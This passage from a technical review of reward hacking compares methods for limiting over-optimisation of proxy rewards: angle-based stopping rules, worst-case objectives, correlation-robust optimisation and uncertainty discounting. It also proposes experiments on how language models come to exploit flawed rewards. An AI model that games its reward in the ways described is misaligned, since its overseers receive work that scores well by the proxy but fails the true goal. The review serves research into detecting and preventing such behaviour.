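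One commenter on the work predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose a program playing the video game *Super Mario* earns a point for each step to the right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so early training also increases a perverse reward for falling into pits. With further training, the program learns to jump over the pit, which lowers the perverse reward. If training had to avoid lowering any reward that it had increased early on, it would stop before the program learned to clear the first obstacle.

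The reply was that the angle limit excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. This is correct, so the rule's usefulness depends almost entirely on how tight a limit the designer can justify. The person who replied called this a big question and didn't think highly of any existing ideas for answering it. The measured losses also somewhat support the objection, because they occurred in small environments where the researchers could compute the angle.

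The angle is much harder to obtain in a large model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data and algorithm used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But comparing the two rewards on a policy's ordinary outputs measures their correlation under that policy, which can be high even when the angle is large, as in the earlier example with one rare answer. Sampling can also make equivalent rewards look far apart, as it did in the robot-arm task. Training stops too soon if the angle is overestimated, while underestimating it can remove all of the protection.

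The rule needs occupancies as well. Karwowski and colleagues propose solving a system of equations for them or estimating them from simulated runs, which may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. A language model that gives ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible answers to each prompt, so nobody could list their probabilities or calculate the exact distance between two such lists. Irregular training is less of a problem. If the proxy's gains don't steadily diminish, the rule may stop training at a poor point, but it still prevents a fall in the true reward because it checks each step.

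### Planning for the worst true reward

Instead of following the usual path and stopping, a designer can look for the policy whose return is best under the least favourable true reward within the angle limit. Karwowski and colleagues show that this policy maximises

proxy return − tan θ · (size of the proxy) · (sideways distance)

The sideways distance is the part of the policy's occupancy at right angles to the proxy's direction. With a single decision, it is zero for a policy that chooses every action equally often. The penalty is there because the unknown part of the true reward could point against any sideways movement.

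In the three-action example, moving along the last leg gains 0.115 in the proxy's direction for every 0.993 sideways. With tan θ = 0.418, the penalty outweighs the gain, so the objective selects the same mixture of A and B as the stopping rule. In the four-action example, the objective selects 58% A and 42% B, slightly past the stopping point of 56% and 44%, because the rule forbids any step that might lose true return, while the objective depends on the total return and allows a small possible loss at the end. Every local maximum of the objective is also a global one, which should make it practical to optimise, but the paper reports no experiments with it.

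Their third method aims to avoid losing return to caution by improving the proxy during training. Whenever the angle limit no longer guarantees that the next step is safe, training pauses and the designer obtains a new proxy with a smaller limit. Suppose the designer in the three-action example pauses when C runs out and obtains the proxy (2, 3, −5). It correctly ranks B above A, but its angle to the true reward is 9.5°, and moving to B scores 0.115, below the threshold of 0.165, so the designer needs another proxy. The proxy (1.2, 3, −4.2) is within 2.2° of the true reward. The same move now scores 0.24, above the new threshold of 0.04, so training can continue to pure B, for a true return of 3.

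Karwowski and colleagues prove that this loop ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests, if the angle limit shrinks towards zero. This works because the policy space has finitely many walls, so a sufficiently accurate proxy is safe to follow along all of them. The hard part is finding a source that can always supply both a better proxy and a correct limit on its error, as the proof assumes. The loop still gives a reason to retrain a reward model at particular moments rather than at regular intervals. It also suggests which judgements to collect. When C has run out, more comparisons between C and the other actions are of little use, but a single reliable comparison between A and B could settle the direction.

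### Two later ways to distrust a proxy

Two methods from April 2026 also make the optimiser more cautious. One allows for any error in the proxy that is consistent with a known correlation, while the other assumes that disagreement between estimates shows where the errors are.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the assumption that proxy and true reward have a known correlation r under the reference policy. They then maximise the return under the worst true reward that fits this description. With both rewards standardised under the reference policy, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

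r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

The first term comes from the part of the true reward that the proxy captures. In the worst case, the rest of the true reward is lowest where the new policy has most increased its visits, and χ² measures how much those visits have changed. The share of that change that produced the proxy gain can't cause a loss, because the rest of the true reward is uncorrelated with the proxy. The formula therefore subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ², which the earlier chi-squared bound did not do.

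The subtraction makes the guarantee tighter. In the example where a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand, the guaranteed gain from always giving the best answer rises from 0.82 to 0.95 standard deviations, closer to the actual gain of 1.00. The policy with the best guarantee now gives the overrated answer 0.4% of the time instead of 1.3%, and its true reward rises from 0.974 to 0.992.

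The formula also closely resembles Karwowski and colleagues' worst-case objective, with the correlation r in place of cos θ and √χ² in place of ordinary distance. If there is one decision and the reference policy chooses every action equally often, the two methods select the same policy. Otherwise, the formula gives more weight to what the reference policy often does, so the designer can estimate r from that policy's outputs, though the estimate misses errors too rare to appear in them.

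Liu and colleagues compared their method with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five environments. The worst-case columns below are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and exclude situations that policy never visits.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, robust method | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, robust method |
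|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method had the better worst case in every environment, as it was designed to. On the true reward, it did better in two environments and worse in three. Part of the difference comes from more careful estimation of how far each policy had moved. When Liu and colleagues gave the χ² penalty the same estimates in the tomato task, its worst case improved to −1.09, better than the robust method's.

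Every worst-case figure for the robust method is negative. A policy identical to the reference policy would score exactly zero, so training did not find the best policy by the method's own criterion. The traffic results at other settings also suggest that the optimisation was poor, though the formula may be sound. A policy trained for r = 0.9 should have the best worst case at r = 0.9, but it scored −9,330 there, while a policy trained for r = 0.3 scored −22. So far, the experiments show that the method is more cautious than its predecessor, but not that it delivers a useful guarantee.

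A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lists, in readable form, the weights under which a policy would do worst, so a designer can see which part of a proxy to repair. Its worst-case results were 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, but these fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the feature set changed to the one in the true reward.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes instead that large errors occur where estimates disagree. The method trains several value estimators and collects reward scores from several annotators. It then ranks actions by

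average estimated value / (1 + λ · (α · estimator disagreement + β · annotator disagreement))

where disagreement is a standard deviation. In the experiments λ is 2 and α and β are ½. An action with an estimated value of 4 and a disagreement of 1 from each source therefore scores 1.33, and loses to an action worth 3 on which everyone agrees.

This assumption fits the earlier case in which reward models agreed on the training data but gave a rambling answer very different scores. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not appear if all the models learn the same mistake, as they might if annotators consistently preferred longer answers. The formula also fails for negative values, because dividing −4 by 3 gives −1.33, which makes an uncertain bad action look better than a certain one.

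Singha tested the method mainly in small grids, where an agent could walk to a goal or collect a misleading reward at trap squares. In the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times with the method and about 4,290 times with a standard learning algorithm, a reduction of 93.6%. Another table in the paper gives 10 and 141 visits for a grid of the same size over the same number of episodes, so the proportion is more trustworthy than the counts.

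The experiment made the traps easy to identify. All the annotators were simulated, and one was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, which builds the method's central assumption into the test. Discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4 in the smallest grid, so the simulated annotators don't account for the whole effect. The agent also had to reach the goal. Its average true return in that grid was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of ordinary learning, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal would also get −4.0.

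Singha also ran two simulated walking tasks, but these had no independent true reward. Singha counted a return close to that of a separately trained walker as success and a much higher return as exploitation, so the results can't show whether a policy avoided hacking or just learned less.

### Experiments that could tell the mechanisms apart

The methods above show that caution can reduce harm, but nearly every mechanism predicts this result. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to change one suspected cause while holding the others constant.

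If gaps in a reward model's data cause the fall in true reward, more data should reduce the fall even when the policy moves just as far. Gao and colleagues tested a basic version of this, and more data did generally help. But more data also makes a proxy more accurate about common answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps. A better test would hold the number of comparisons and the KL divergence fixed, and vary only whether the comparisons came from the reference policy or from the policy in training. If the gaps are the cause, true reward should fall much less when the comparisons come from the policy in training.

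To test for heavy-tailed error, a researcher could subtract the true reward from the proxy reward for each output of an optimised policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, a few outputs should account for most of the proxy gain, as in the earlier construction where 1% of outputs raised the average by 10. If the proxy instead neglects some features, nearly every output should be somewhat overrated. Neither Kwa and colleagues' measurements nor Zhang and colleagues' training runs with artificially heavy tails show what the errors of a normally trained policy look like after optimisation. Gao and colleagues' setup would suit this test because the gold model can score every output, but the researcher would first have to put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale.

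Tracking how the true and proxy rewards covary during training would test the account of the turning point. Under a natural gradient, the true reward should peak when their covariance across the policy's current outputs reaches zero. For ordinary policy gradient, the calculation has to weight each output by the square of its probability. A negative covariance alone wouldn't identify the cause. The policy's outputs could now be mainly familiar ones that the proxy ranks wrongly, as in the geometric account, or they could include unfamiliar ones that the proxy scores too highly. Repeating the calculation on a fixed sample from the reference policy, reweighted to match the new policy, would help to separate these two causes. Karwowski and colleagues did something similar when they tracked the direction of travel for five proxies in an environment with three states. For two of the proxies, a jump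 at a wall crossed the stopping threshold. Repeating this for language models would require more information than average reward curves contain.

Competition for a limited resource is an easier explanation to test. If it is right, loosening the limit should postpone the fall. In the example with two features and one unit of effort, the fall begins when the proxy reward reaches 0.89. With two units, it would begin at 1.34. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model would suit such a test. If a lack of space caused the missing answers, a limit well above 308 words, where the reward for length levelled off, should bring many of them back. The medical study with a checklist reward ran the reverse test by halving the maximum length, and found little sign of a shortage of space.

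If learning dynamics control when an exploit appears, its starting probability should matter a lot. In the earlier case with an honest answer and an exploit, raising the exploit's starting share from 0.1% to 1% would cut the time until it makes up half of all outputs from 2,532 to 270 under ordinary policy gradient, but only from 35 to 23 under a natural gradient. Deng and colleagues' training runs give partial and mixed evidence, since models that hacked more before training did not always reach frequent hacking sooner. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model to use a known exploit at several rates, then give them all the same flawed reward, learning rate and order of problems. The exploit's starting rate should matter much less for an agent that can work out the exploit by reasoning, so the same experiment could help show whether a model found its exploit by chance or by reasoning.
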